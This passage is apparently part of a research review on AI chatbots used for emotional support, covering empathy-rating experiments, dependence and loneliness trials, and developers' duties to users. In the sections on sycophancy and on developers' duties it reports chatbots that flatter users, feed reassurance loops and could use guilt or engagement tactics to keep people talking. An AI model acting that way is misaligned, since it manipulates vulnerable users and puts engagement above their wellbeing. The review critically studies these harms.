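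However, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found little sign that people rate advice lower when they think an AI wrote it. Participants rated advice for someone facing a breakup, some written by people and some by GPT-4. GPT-4's advice had an advantage of 0.41 in overall quality and 0.50 in recognizing emotions. Labeling the advice as human or AI had no statistically significant effect on any rating.

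| Experiment | People compared | What they rated | Drop with an AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy in a reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy in a reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | 700 | Empathy in medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 486 | Quality of advice to someone else | About 0.16, not significant |

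Festor and colleagues used a strict threshold for significance, and average ratings were lower with the AI label on every measure, so the label probably still lowers ratings slightly. They had also picked the most human-sounding texts and excluded 288 of their 931 participants for not recalling what they had read about the author. The difference may also arise because participants were reading advice meant for somebody else. If people mind the AI label because it means nobody made an effort for them, they should mind it less when the message isn't for them.

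How much the AI label lowers ratings also depends on what the reply offers. Rubin and colleagues found that the drop came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Zhao found a similar pattern, with a smaller, nonsignificant drop in how understood people felt. In the medical study, the label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability but did not affect how easy people found the advice to follow. People apparently accept that a program can understand and explain things but doubt that it shares their feelings.

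These figures may be too low, because participants don't always believe the label. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, people who chatted with a human through a computer agreed almost as strongly as chatbot users that they had been talking to a machine (5.12 against 5.92). In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic. If many people told that a human had replied had such doubts, a reply that clearly came from a person would have done better still.

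The experiments offer little evidence that people will tell a program things they would hide from a person, which would have been a compensating advantage of the AI label. The medical study found no significant overall difference in disclosure, and neither did *Digital Confessions*, in which 286 people confided in a human or a chatbot. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people revealed more to the chatbot that posed as a person. Some people clearly find a program easier to confide in, but people in general don't seem to.

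Hatch and colleagues report what looks like a far larger discount. Their panel members gave replies an average of 29.5 when they guessed that a therapist had written them and 23.8 when they guessed ChatGPT. This gap is more than three times as large as the one between replies that therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. But the researchers didn't assign these guesses, and a person who finds a reply cold may conclude for that reason that ChatGPT wrote it.

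### When people know the source and still prefer AI's reply

Real users normally know they are talking to a program, so the AI's wording has to make up for the lower ratings people give replies they believe came from AI. In the experiment with crisis-line volunteers, labeling the replies with their true source cut GPT-4's lead in compassion from 0.83 to 0.38 points, and raters chose its reply 62 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. But the raters were third parties who read the two replies side by side.

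People who receive a reply themselves can react in the same way. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a deck of cards marked "human" and one marked "AI", and got a reply that really came from that source. In the first two studies, participants imagined themselves in painful situations, such as a father's sudden death. On a 7-point scale, they rated AI's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than those written by undergraduate research assistants. AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points against carefully selected human replies, some by crisis responders. It was 0.26 points in a fourth study, where 148 people described real events from their own lives and strangers or ChatGPT replied.

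AI's lead therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with. No participant in these studies heard from a friend or from a therapist who knew them. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, so AI's scores come from cases where the participant was willing to hear from AI.

To address that problem, Shi and colleagues ran two experiments in which they asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner and told them which it was. The conversations lasted five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human partners were other participants. Only participants who had preferred an AI rated its support as better than a person's.

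This affects how to interpret the chatbot trials and alliance scores, because most participants had volunteered to use a chatbot. If a clinic gave a chatbot to everyone on its waiting list, many of them would have asked for a person, and their ratings may well be less favorable.

### Whom people turn to

In all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, people mildly preferred the human reply, choosing it between 57 and 62 percent of the time. In the study with real events, about a quarter of participants chose AI for most of their experiences. Rubin and colleagues found a stronger preference for humans. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants in that research would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than take a chatbot's immediately. Waiting is easier for a paid participant than for someone panicking at 2 a.m.

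People who choose an AI seem to have different expectations from those who choose a person. Across the three experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants expected a person to be more supportive than an AI (*d* = 0.43) but also more judgmental (*d* = 0.71). Those who chose AI still expected slightly more support from a person, but apparently gave up some support to avoid being judged.

The preference for people is much stronger when someone imagines being in therapy. Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked 201 adults how acceptable they would find therapy if the therapist did or didn't use AI to help decide what to say. According to Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*, therapy without AI scored 6.57 out of 7. Acceptability fell to about 3.7 in text chats and 3.5 in video sessions when the therapist used AI openly, and to below 2 when the therapist hid it.

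Secrecy explains only part of this drop, since open use alone accounted for about 3 points. Participants judged a description of the arrangement without reading any replies, so good wording couldn't win them over. They were also picturing a human therapist, from whom they could expect personal attention, so the use of AI could disappoint them in a way it wouldn't disappoint someone who opens ChatGPT. The survey gives therapists reason to be cautious about using AI in sessions, but it doesn't show that people dislike AI counselors themselves. People who were familiar with therapy chatbots were slightly more accepting of open use.

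### What the discount means for the view that perception is enough

Inzlicht and colleagues judge AI's empathy by how it makes the recipient feel. Labeling a message as AI changes that feeling, so the lower value people give labeled messages is consistent with this view. But it also means that the feeling depends partly on what people believe about the source. However much developers improve a chatbot's wording, its messages will still lack some of the value people get from messages they think a human wrote.

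At the same time, these experiments are evidence against the idea that a message helps only if it comes from someone who cares. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, no person had written any of the replies, so the participants who felt more cared for were mistaken. In the 2018 experiment, everyone had a human partner, and those who didn't know it apparently felt no worse than those who did. The immediate benefit depends on what the user believes, whether or not the belief is true. An AI counselor can't honestly encourage the belief that a person is answering, so it has to do without this part of the benefit.

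The discount is fairly small, though. Zhao's participants rated the replies they attributed to AI about 8.5 out of 10 for empathy, so most of the impression of empathy remained. Perry's account correctly predicts a discount that is largest for shared feeling and care. It fits the findings on effort less well. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken effort, as Perry would expect, but they also thought that AI had put in more effort than the human writers. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write such a reply. If so, a long and careful message can give an impression of effort even when readers know that a program produced it in seconds.

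Researchers on both sides have tested their own ideas. Perry is an author of the paper by Rubin and colleagues, and Inzlicht is an author of the two papers that found AI's replies more empathic or compassionate. Their results agree more than their conclusions do. In Inzlicht's papers, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that people rated replies lower when they believed AI wrote them, and Wenger and colleagues also found that people would rather hear from a person.

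### From one reply to weeks of counseling

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers or students who responded to a single message or a short chat. They wrote about ordinary upsets or imagined worse ones, and few were looking for treatment. Warm replies may also become less convincing with repetition. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes replies that follow a template, which people would hardly notice in one message but might find grating by the twentieth.

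Lower ratings of empathy may also have little effect on recovery. If the AI label lowers the alliance by as much as it lowers perceived empathy (0.34 standard deviations), and the correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in human therapy is entirely causal, the label would reduce a client's improvement by about 0.09 standard deviations, or half a point on the PHQ-9. Most people would not notice a difference that small. The true effect could be larger if people in serious distress care more about whether somebody is there, or if the drop in perceived empathy makes them quit early.

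Researchers could test this over several weeks by giving two groups the same AI-written messages. For one group, a therapist would read and approve each message before it was sent, without changing it. Everyone would know the arrangement, so no one would be deceived. If symptoms fell more in the group with the therapist, the therapist's attention would have helped. The medical study suggests the effect may be modest, because advice attributed to a doctor working with AI seemed no more empathic than advice attributed to AI alone.

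The discount may also change as people get used to AI. Cheryl Wakslak, who ran the Bing Chat experiment with Yin and Jia, raised this possibility in Labroots (2024). In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, including those who had wanted a person. In a later 28-day study that the researchers ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. They became more inclined to take personal matters to an AI and less inclined to take them to people, but only when the conversations turned personal. These shifts in preference don't establish that the discount shrank. People may turn to AI more often because it is easy and pleasant to talk to, and still feel that the same words would mean more from a person.

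## Reliance on AI counselors in everyday use

Researchers have studied everyday use of chatbots mostly through interviews, diaries, surveys and forum posts, plus a few trials that lasted several weeks. A five-minute experiment can't show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for months, and in everyday life people decide for themselves how often to use one and when to stop. Many users in these studies value the chatbot because they don't have to give it anything in return. This one-sidedness could also harm them if they stop turning to friends or are never told that they are wrong.

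### What users say they gain

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults for *Engagement-Optimized Care*, all of whom used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. They recruited through flyers, a TikTok video and professional and community networks, and chose people who differed in age, gender and ethnicity. One participant took everyday troubles to a chatbot because friends and family get tired of someone who always complains. Another thought that the people you love will never see you as a burden, but added that "you still don't want to be a burden." Using a chatbot removed that person's worry, which reassurance from friends probably would not have done.

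It's unclear how common this motive is. It was the most common reason in the American survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, which listed it as an option. The Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues didn't list it, and only 6 of 349 participants wrote it in. People tend to tick reasons that are on a list and overlook ones that aren't, so the American survey may overstate how common the motive is, and the Belgian one almost certainly understates it.

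Users mention freedom from judgment at least as often. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used generative AI for emotional support at least weekly. They recruited through university platforms, social media and word of mouth, and excluded anyone taking mental health medication. Most participants were young and lived in British cities. Each wrote at least three diary entries over two weeks and then gave an interview. Seventeen said they felt safer from judgment or gossip with AI than with people. One saw the one-sidedness as a benefit, explaining that AI has no thoughts or feelings and so "can't form opinions about you."

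Twenty-two of the 24 also described feeling better during or after their conversations. But Volpato and colleagues accepted only people who already used AI every week, and someone who felt worse after confiding in a chatbot would probably have stopped.

Users who don't feel judged by a chatbot may still fear that other people will judge them for using it. Thirteen of the 24 users had faced stigma or conflict over their use of AI, and one said it would be embarrassing if others saw the conversations. Many people don't tell even their therapist or counselor about these conversations, including 71 of the 111 members of the Belgian public who were in treatment. A therapist who doesn't know about the chatbot can't correct its bad advice or find out what the client tells it but leaves out of sessions.

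The Belgian public's most common reason for using a chatbot was its constant availability (70.3 percent), and about half said they felt well supported. A friend could also answer at 3 a.m., but would have to give up sleep to do so. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study used chatbots when their therapist was unavailable, or for matters that seemed too small to bring to a friend.

Some users would rather have talked to a person. One participant said they couldn't afford therapy at $200, or even at the reduced rate an online service had offered. Another wished they had somebody to talk to and didn't want anyone else to be in the same position. Nine participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues had started using AI for other purposes and later began discussing emotional topics, some by accident. An American participant noticed the change only when a conversation with the chatbot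 upset them.

### Tasks, goals and bonds on Reddit

People who agree to an interview about their chatbot may like it more than most users do. Posts on mental health forums are a useful check, because people often write them when something is going wrong. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) started with 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, dated November 2022 to August 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 5,126 posts about AI for therapy or emotional support. In 3,605 of these, people described their own use, and in the rest they asked for advice or other people's experiences.

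Language models then labeled the posts by the writer's sentiment toward AI (positive, negative or neutral). They also labeled the three parts of the alliance: whether the AI helped with therapeutic tasks such as coping or reflection, whether it fit the writer's goals, and whether the writer felt a strong or weak bond. The table shows how strongly each part was associated with positive or negative sentiment. Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect association).

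| Part of the alliance | Posts compared | Association with sentiment (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,414 | 0.93 |
| Goals | 1,954 | 0.79 |
| Bond | 855 | 0.12 |

The figure for tasks is so high partly because the two labels overlap. Someone who writes that ChatGPT helps them cope will nearly always sound positive about ChatGPT, so the association comes close to measuring the same opinion twice. Among CanRelax and Selfapy users, improvement was also linked more strongly to tasks than to bond, but those results have a similar problem.

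The weak association for the bond is harder to explain, because we would expect people who feel supported and understood by a chatbot to write about it positively. Labeling errors are an unlikely explanation, since the model matched human labels better on the bond than on tasks or goals. Aghakhani and Rezapour found that negative posts describing a strong bond frequently mentioned addiction or emotional dependence. A person can feel deeply understood by a chatbot and still write negatively about it because they can't stop talking to it.

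Companionship was among the uses with more negative posts, and people who used AI for companionship mentioned dependence most often. Posts about functional support, such as help organizing daily life, were more positive. Writers who compared AI with human therapy described AI as worse in 639 posts, as a complement in 478 and as better in 163.

Just over half of the Reddit posts mentioned a risk or limitation, whereas only 11 percent of respondents from the Belgian public reported a negative experience and 80 percent found their chatbot helpful. The two studies measured different things in different groups. The Belgians had answered a call for users of AI chatbots, while many people on Reddit were looking for help with a problem, so neither study gives a good estimate for the average user.

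### When users need someone to disagree

Tirelessness is one of AI's clearest advantages, but it can be a disadvantage for people who seek reassurance compulsively. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether they could have hit a pedestrian without noticing. The answer calms them for a few minutes, then the doubt returns and they ask again. Each round of relief teaches them to rely on asking. Friends eventually lose patience and a good therapist deliberately declines to answer, but a chatbot may answer all night. Aghakhani and Rezapour found a close link between reassurance-seeking and reports of such loops, and posts about seeking reassurance this way were often negative.

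A chatbot can also prolong distress by asking for more detail. One woman in the study by Vecchione and colleagues said a chatbot's continued questions made her spiral further, and that a conversation with a human therapist later resolved the matter. Another participant thought the chatbot encouraged them to analyze every small event when they could have moved on sooner. Several participants had instructed the chatbot not to flatter them. This can help, but it relies on users knowing that they need to hear an objection, which they are least likely to know when they are very upset.

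These accounts come from a handful of people, but there is now experimental evidence that agreeable AI affects how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed a sample matching the US census for three weeks. By the end of those three weeks, people using sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they had become less satisfied with their real-world interactions. This result supports Inzlicht and colleagues' warning that endless sympathy from AI could make ordinary people seem cold.

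When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between AI response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Feeling understood is therefore a poor guide to a counselor's quality, though it may be pleasant and sometimes helpful in itself. Because users prefer sycophancy, a company that trains its chatbot on their preferences will tend to make it more agreeable unless it takes steps to prevent this.

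Theorists of rupture and repair would worry most that users lose practice at give and take. None of these studies measured whether chatbot users become worse at handling a quarrel or noticing what a friend needs. Lower satisfaction with other people might weaken these skills if users start avoiding the effort, but three weeks is too short to find out.

### Dependence and the four-week trial

Dependence usually means that people struggle to stop, or that they go on despite harm. Someone may talk to a chatbot every evening without being dependent on it, simply because they find it useful, as others find a diary useful. In the study by Vecchione and colleagues, a man who had used a chatbot for hours at a time described something like withdrawal when he cut back. Other participants complained that the chatbot ended every reply with a question, and that it still added a last word after they had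 told it to stop. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that dependence is a predictable result of designing for engagement. That is plausible, but interviews with 18 people can't show how often dependence happens or how much of it the design causes.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The 28-day study that Shi and colleagues describe almost certainly drew on the same experiment, because it had the same number of participants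 and also involved OpenAI.

Only the comparisons between assigned groups were randomized. The voice versions appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence slightly compared with text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks than before, but everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have become less lonely without one.

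The more alarming findings are correlations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the study, socialized less, and reported more problematic use. The apparent advantage of voice also shrank among heavy users. But the study didn't assign participants to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more.

Critics of the trial have made this objection and recommended analyzing each person's change in loneliness instead of their final score. That wouldn't help much, because Fang and colleagues had already adjusted for loneliness at the start, so a very lonely person who improved a great deal would count as having improved. Neither method can account for events during the month. If someone's partner moves out in the second week, they may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing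 the other.

The critics also object to the choice of comparison group. Fang and colleagues compared the other groups with people who could talk about anything, but many of those people presumably talked about personal matters too. Comparing personal with impersonal topics would better test whether confiding in a chatbot does harm, and the results of that comparison don't suggest that it does. Heavy use was associated with greater dependence particularly among people assigned impersonal topics, which we would not expect if emotional conversations made people dependent.

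Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user spent less than 28 minutes a day on it. The critics reasonably doubt that a few extra minutes a day made anyone much lonelier. By the same reasoning, the trial provides little evidence about the safety of heavy use. In the diaries that Vecchione and colleagues collected, single sessions lasted up to four hours. A better trial would randomly assign people to different amounts of use, perhaps by limiting their time, and would last longer than a month.

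### Loneliness over weeks and months

A chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. In one of the studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to an AI companion helped about as much as interacting with another person. But repeated use may not make people less lonely over time. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9 percent. The chatbot did no better than the journal.

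The trial bears on one-sidedness because only the students who texted each other had a mutual relationship, in which each could both talk and listen. But they also knew that a person was answering, and they might have met on campus, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the relationship being mutual. The trial also had no group whose members, like a therapist's clients, got human responses without having to support the person responding.

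Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared daily conversations with the companion app Replika with daily word games. After 21 days, they found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness or on people's relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the results, adds that four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. With only 183 participants, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small one. Participants also used Replika because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion may get attached more easily.

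Longer studies have followed people who chose to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not significantly predict change on a broader, more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn puts more emphasis on chatbots making people lonely, but says only that this may happen.

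Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for signs that chatbots replace contact with people. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, through the survey platform Prolific, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Those who were then using chatbots intensively, seeking companionship from them or telling them personal things spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

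These links are very weak. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and the corresponding difference in well-being was 0.02. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and well-being, so the data can't show that chatbot use came first. People whose friends had moved away might well have turned to a chatbot. Use at the start of the study had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

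Lonely people may be affected differently, but the evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, whereas the Kai trial found larger reductions in anxiety among lonely students. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kai offered therapeutic exercises with clinicians in the background, and its users were randomly assigned. The people in the Stanford study may have sought support from AI companions because they were already having a hard time and had few other people to turn to.

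Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of displacement in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked more than 30 services. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more contact with people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

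Few of these people used ChatGPT as a counselor. Only 3.2 percent of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and most used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. They may have become less lonely because they had to ask other people for small favors again. Some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. If such requests keep people in touch, confiding in a friend probably does too. People who avoid burdening their friends may therefore miss chances to become closer to them, though the trial didn't test either idea.

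The result is also less certain than the design suggests. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who gave it up for two weeks may have expected to benefit. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being.

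Zhao and colleagues note that other experiments of similar length also found little change in well-being. One of these, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), is especially relevant because it varied the apparent relationship. The researchers adjusted a model internally to encourage or discourage a personal relationship with the user, and participants talked to it in 20 daily sessions. If a warmer relationship with AI greatly improved or harmed people's lives, this experiment should have found clearer signs of it. It does not rule out smaller effects, or effects on people in treatment.

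### When a chatbot changes or closes

A company can alter or withdraw a chatbot that someone relies on without that user's consent. In 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from its app. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025. OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, brought it back for paying users after complaints, and later retired it.

The man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues who felt withdrawal when he cut back gives the fullest account of how this reliance can affect someone. He had stopped going to therapy, partly because of the cost, and had spent months building a romantic companion with GPT-4o. He knew that it wasn't real and didn't care about him, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to it. When OpenAI withdrew the model, he felt that the company had "lobotomized" his companion. It began refusing to discuss things they had always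 talked about. He tried to recreate it on another platform, but got only a poor copy.

His distress seems real, and it didn't depend on a mistaken belief that somebody was there. But he is one person, and he supplied much of that study's most striking evidence on attachment and dependence. His relationship was romantic, so we can't assume that someone who uses ChatGPT to talk through arguments with a sister would react the same way.

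The evidence about companion apps is somewhat broader. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by Julian De Freitas and coauthors, who found that after a chatbot changes, users may no longer see it as the one they had bonded with, which can lead to reactions like grief and to lower well-being. This research goes beyond anecdote, but it concerns companions, whose users are looking for a relationship. The many online complaints about GPT-4o show that some users were upset, but don't indicate how many, because those who switched to the next model without trouble had little reason to post.

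Woebot's high bond ratings are weak evidence of how its users felt about the closure, because many of the new users who gave them may have left long before the app closed. A program's exercises may also make its loss easier to bear, since someone who has learned to question gloomy thoughts can keep doing so without the app, while someone who mainly valued its company would have nothing left. Nobody seems to have tested this.

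In the deactivation trial, two weeks without AI didn't noticeably worsen people's mood, which is slightly reassuring. But the participants had agreed to stop, received up to $80 for it and knew when they could start again. People who felt unable to go two weeks without ChatGPT presumably didn't sign up.

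## What is owed to users who owe nothing back

Many people like AI counselors because they don't have to do anything for the counselor in return. These users may still be owed something, because at least some duties don't depend on repayment. Parents, for example, have duties to a newborn who has done nothing for them. Philosophers disagree about where such duties come from, and the answer affects what the makers of AI counselors owe their users.

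### Duties from exchange

Contractarians tie duty most closely to exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that, on their view, moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to because each gains from cooperation. Someone who can neither contribute to that cooperation nor disrupt it has no obvious place in the agreement. Critics object that this seems to exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* concedes that such theories can't guarantee protection for the vulnerable, so their defenders must argue that this guarantee is too much to demand.

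Users of AI counselors owe the chatbot nothing, but most give its maker a subscription fee, or their data and attention. A contractarian can therefore hold the company to its side of the bargain. But the company writes the terms, and a person in distress can't realistically negotiate better ones. Someone who uses a free service and brings the company no revenue would have the weakest claim, even if they depended on the service most.

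Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether we could justify a principle to each person it affects, whether or not that person has anything to trade. A company would struggle to justify to its users a principle that let it encourage them to rely on a program and then ignore how that reliance affected them.

### From reliance to duty

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that we have duties to everyone who is vulnerable to our choices, not only to people we have made promises to. A passage quoted in *Promises and Contracts* says that even a promise matters mainly because the other person makes plans that depend on it. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, stresses that people are always vulnerable to someone in particular and in a particular way. For example, a ChatGPT user is vulnerable to OpenAI's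 decisions about the model, so on Goodin's account OpenAI has a duty to that user that a rival company doesn't.

If vulnerability alone created special duties, it would seem to create too many. A singer whose songs help a stranger through a divorce doesn't then owe it to the stranger to keep recording. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* accepts Goodin's claim that some special duties arise without anyone volunteering for them, but argues that many also have a voluntary element. The singer has done nothing to take responsibility for the stranger, whereas a doctor takes responsibility for a patient by accepting them.

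Fiduciary theory includes this element. A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in the interest of someone who depends on one's judgment, as a trustee must for a child whose money they manage. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers can have such duties to their users. Control over someone's important interests isn't enough, because employers have that without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, and the user must reasonably rely on this. Lange thinks a company can give such an undertaking through a product's design, without a contract. Applied to an AI counselor, the argument has four steps:

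1. The company offers a program that presents itself as acting for the user.
2. The user reasonably relies on it for something important, such as their mental health.
3. The company controls how the program behaves, and the user can't check or correct what the company does with that control.
4. Anyone who invites this kind of reliance must use their control in the interest of the person relying on them.

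None of these steps depends on what the user gives back. TeachPrivacy's *AI companies should have information fiduciary duties* points out that courts have no fixed list of fiduciary relationships, so it also doesn't matter much that AI counselors are new.

The first step is the easiest to dispute, because most people use general-purpose chatbots that nobody sold them as counselors. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, replies that an assistant meets the conditions if someone uses it for months, customizes it and entrusts it with personal information. But that mostly shows that the user relies on it, not that the company committed to anything, since a person can also confide in a word processor for years. Lange argues more convincingly that a company takes on some responsibility for such use if it can foresee it and permits it without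 changing the product, though less than if it had designed for it. The company can either steer people away from this use or accept the duties that come with it.

A company might also say that its terms of service rule out any such duty and that users know they are talking to a program. Lange compares this to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points to a disclaimer in the contract. The disclaimer doesn't cancel duties that the adviser's conduct created. The comparison is convincing when the disclaimer is in terms that hardly anyone reads. But if a chatbot says clearly, when it matters, what it can't promise, that may change what the user can reasonably rely on.

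Some legal scholars think fiduciary duties are themselves contractual, because they are the terms people would have agreed to if they had bargained. But few users would knowingly agree to a counselor that flatters them to keep them subscribed, so the two accounts support many of the same duties. They differ most over people who have nothing to bargain with.

### The user's part in being cared for

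In the philosopher of education Nel Noddings's account, the person who receives care has a part to play but owes nothing in return. *Caring in education* describes a carer as someone who pays close attention to another person and feels moved to help with what that person needs. The other person must then recognize the care and respond, as when a baby smiles or a student "simply pursue[s] her own project more confidently." Without some such response, Noddings doesn't call the relation caring.

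Bennett (2023) argues in *Degrees of Care* that Noddings's requirement that the person receiving care acknowledge it is too strict, because incomplete care is still care. For example, a nurse's kindness to a patient who is too depressed to notice it still counts as care. If Noddings is describing what makes a relation complete, Bennett's objection loses some of its force, but neither view excuses a company from its duties to a user who never responds.

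A chatbot probably doesn't meet Noddings's requirements for a carer, and a grateful message to it may never reach anyone who cares. Still, the response Noddings looks for, such as a student getting on with her own work after receiving good care, is a useful guide to what developers should measure. To find out whether its counselor had helped, a company would look for something similar in users' lives, as well as how often they return.

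### Who has these duties

Several companies may be involved in one chatbot, and Lange assigns each duties according to what it controls. If a startup builds a counselor on another firm's language model, the startup is responsible for the personality it wrote and for monitoring how users are doing, while the other firm is responsible for any tendency to flatter that its training produced. Lange leaves open who has duties to someone who runs a model on their own computer.

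A therapist who recommends an app has duties too, because the patient relies on the therapist's judgment in choosing it. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board advises therapists to consider a patient's digital skills and risk factors before using an AI tool, and to check its output more often when the risk is greater. A therapist can ask at the next session what the app suggested, but can't inspect its training or stop an update, so the developer still has duties of its own.

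The program may be incapable of having duties, but people can still judge its conduct. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* describes a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and hold them to objective standards. We could then compare a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user with what a competent counselor would have done, without asking what the chatbot intended. Even if AI systems turned out to be moral agents, their makers would still be responsible, just as a firm that writes its advisers' scripts is responsible for the reliance those scripts produce, whatever duties the advisers have themselves.

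### Whether users owe the AI anything

Users' feelings don't settle whether they owe a chatbot anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* distinguishes duties that come from a relationship, such as friendship, from natural duties, which we owe to anyone with certain traits, such as rationality or the ability to suffer. If a chatbot could suffer, its users would have a reason not to torment it, even if they felt no obligation to it. A teenager may also feel guilty about leaving a companion app without owing it anything.

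Even if users had a duty not to be cruel to an AI, that wouldn't oblige them to keep it company. Most users also have little power over what happens to a model, so on Goodin's account any duty to look after it would fall mainly on the developer, who can retrain or delete it. Uncertainty about whether AIs have feelings doesn't entitle a company to have its chatbot tell users that it will be sad if they leave.

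### Particular duties and their difficulties

Honesty requires an AI counselor to say that it is a program when someone asks, and not to claim feelings that nobody has good reason to think it has. Saying that it feels nothing would also claim too much, so it could say that there is no good evidence that it has feelings. Honesty also applies to promises. Lange thinks the maker of a chatbot that says "I'll always be here for you" should be willing to stand behind the promise or design the chatbot not to make it. The main objection is that honesty may reduce the benefit, but an AI label lowers ratings of empathy only modestly. Reminders in every message would be tiresome, but a single warning at sign-up isn't enough because, as Lange points out, people forget it or assume that the present conversation is an exception.

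A counselor also shouldn't use guilt or flattery to keep people talking. Lange treats this as a conflict of interest, like that of a trustee who invests a client's money in his own business, which is wrong even if the investment pays off. Training a chatbot to benefit users creates no conflict. Training it to satisfy them is risky, because satisfaction is an imperfect guide to benefit. The actual conflict arises when a company trains it to keep users or make money from them. Lange's rule is to remove such a conflict or keep it from affecting decisions, and to stop the activity if neither is possible.

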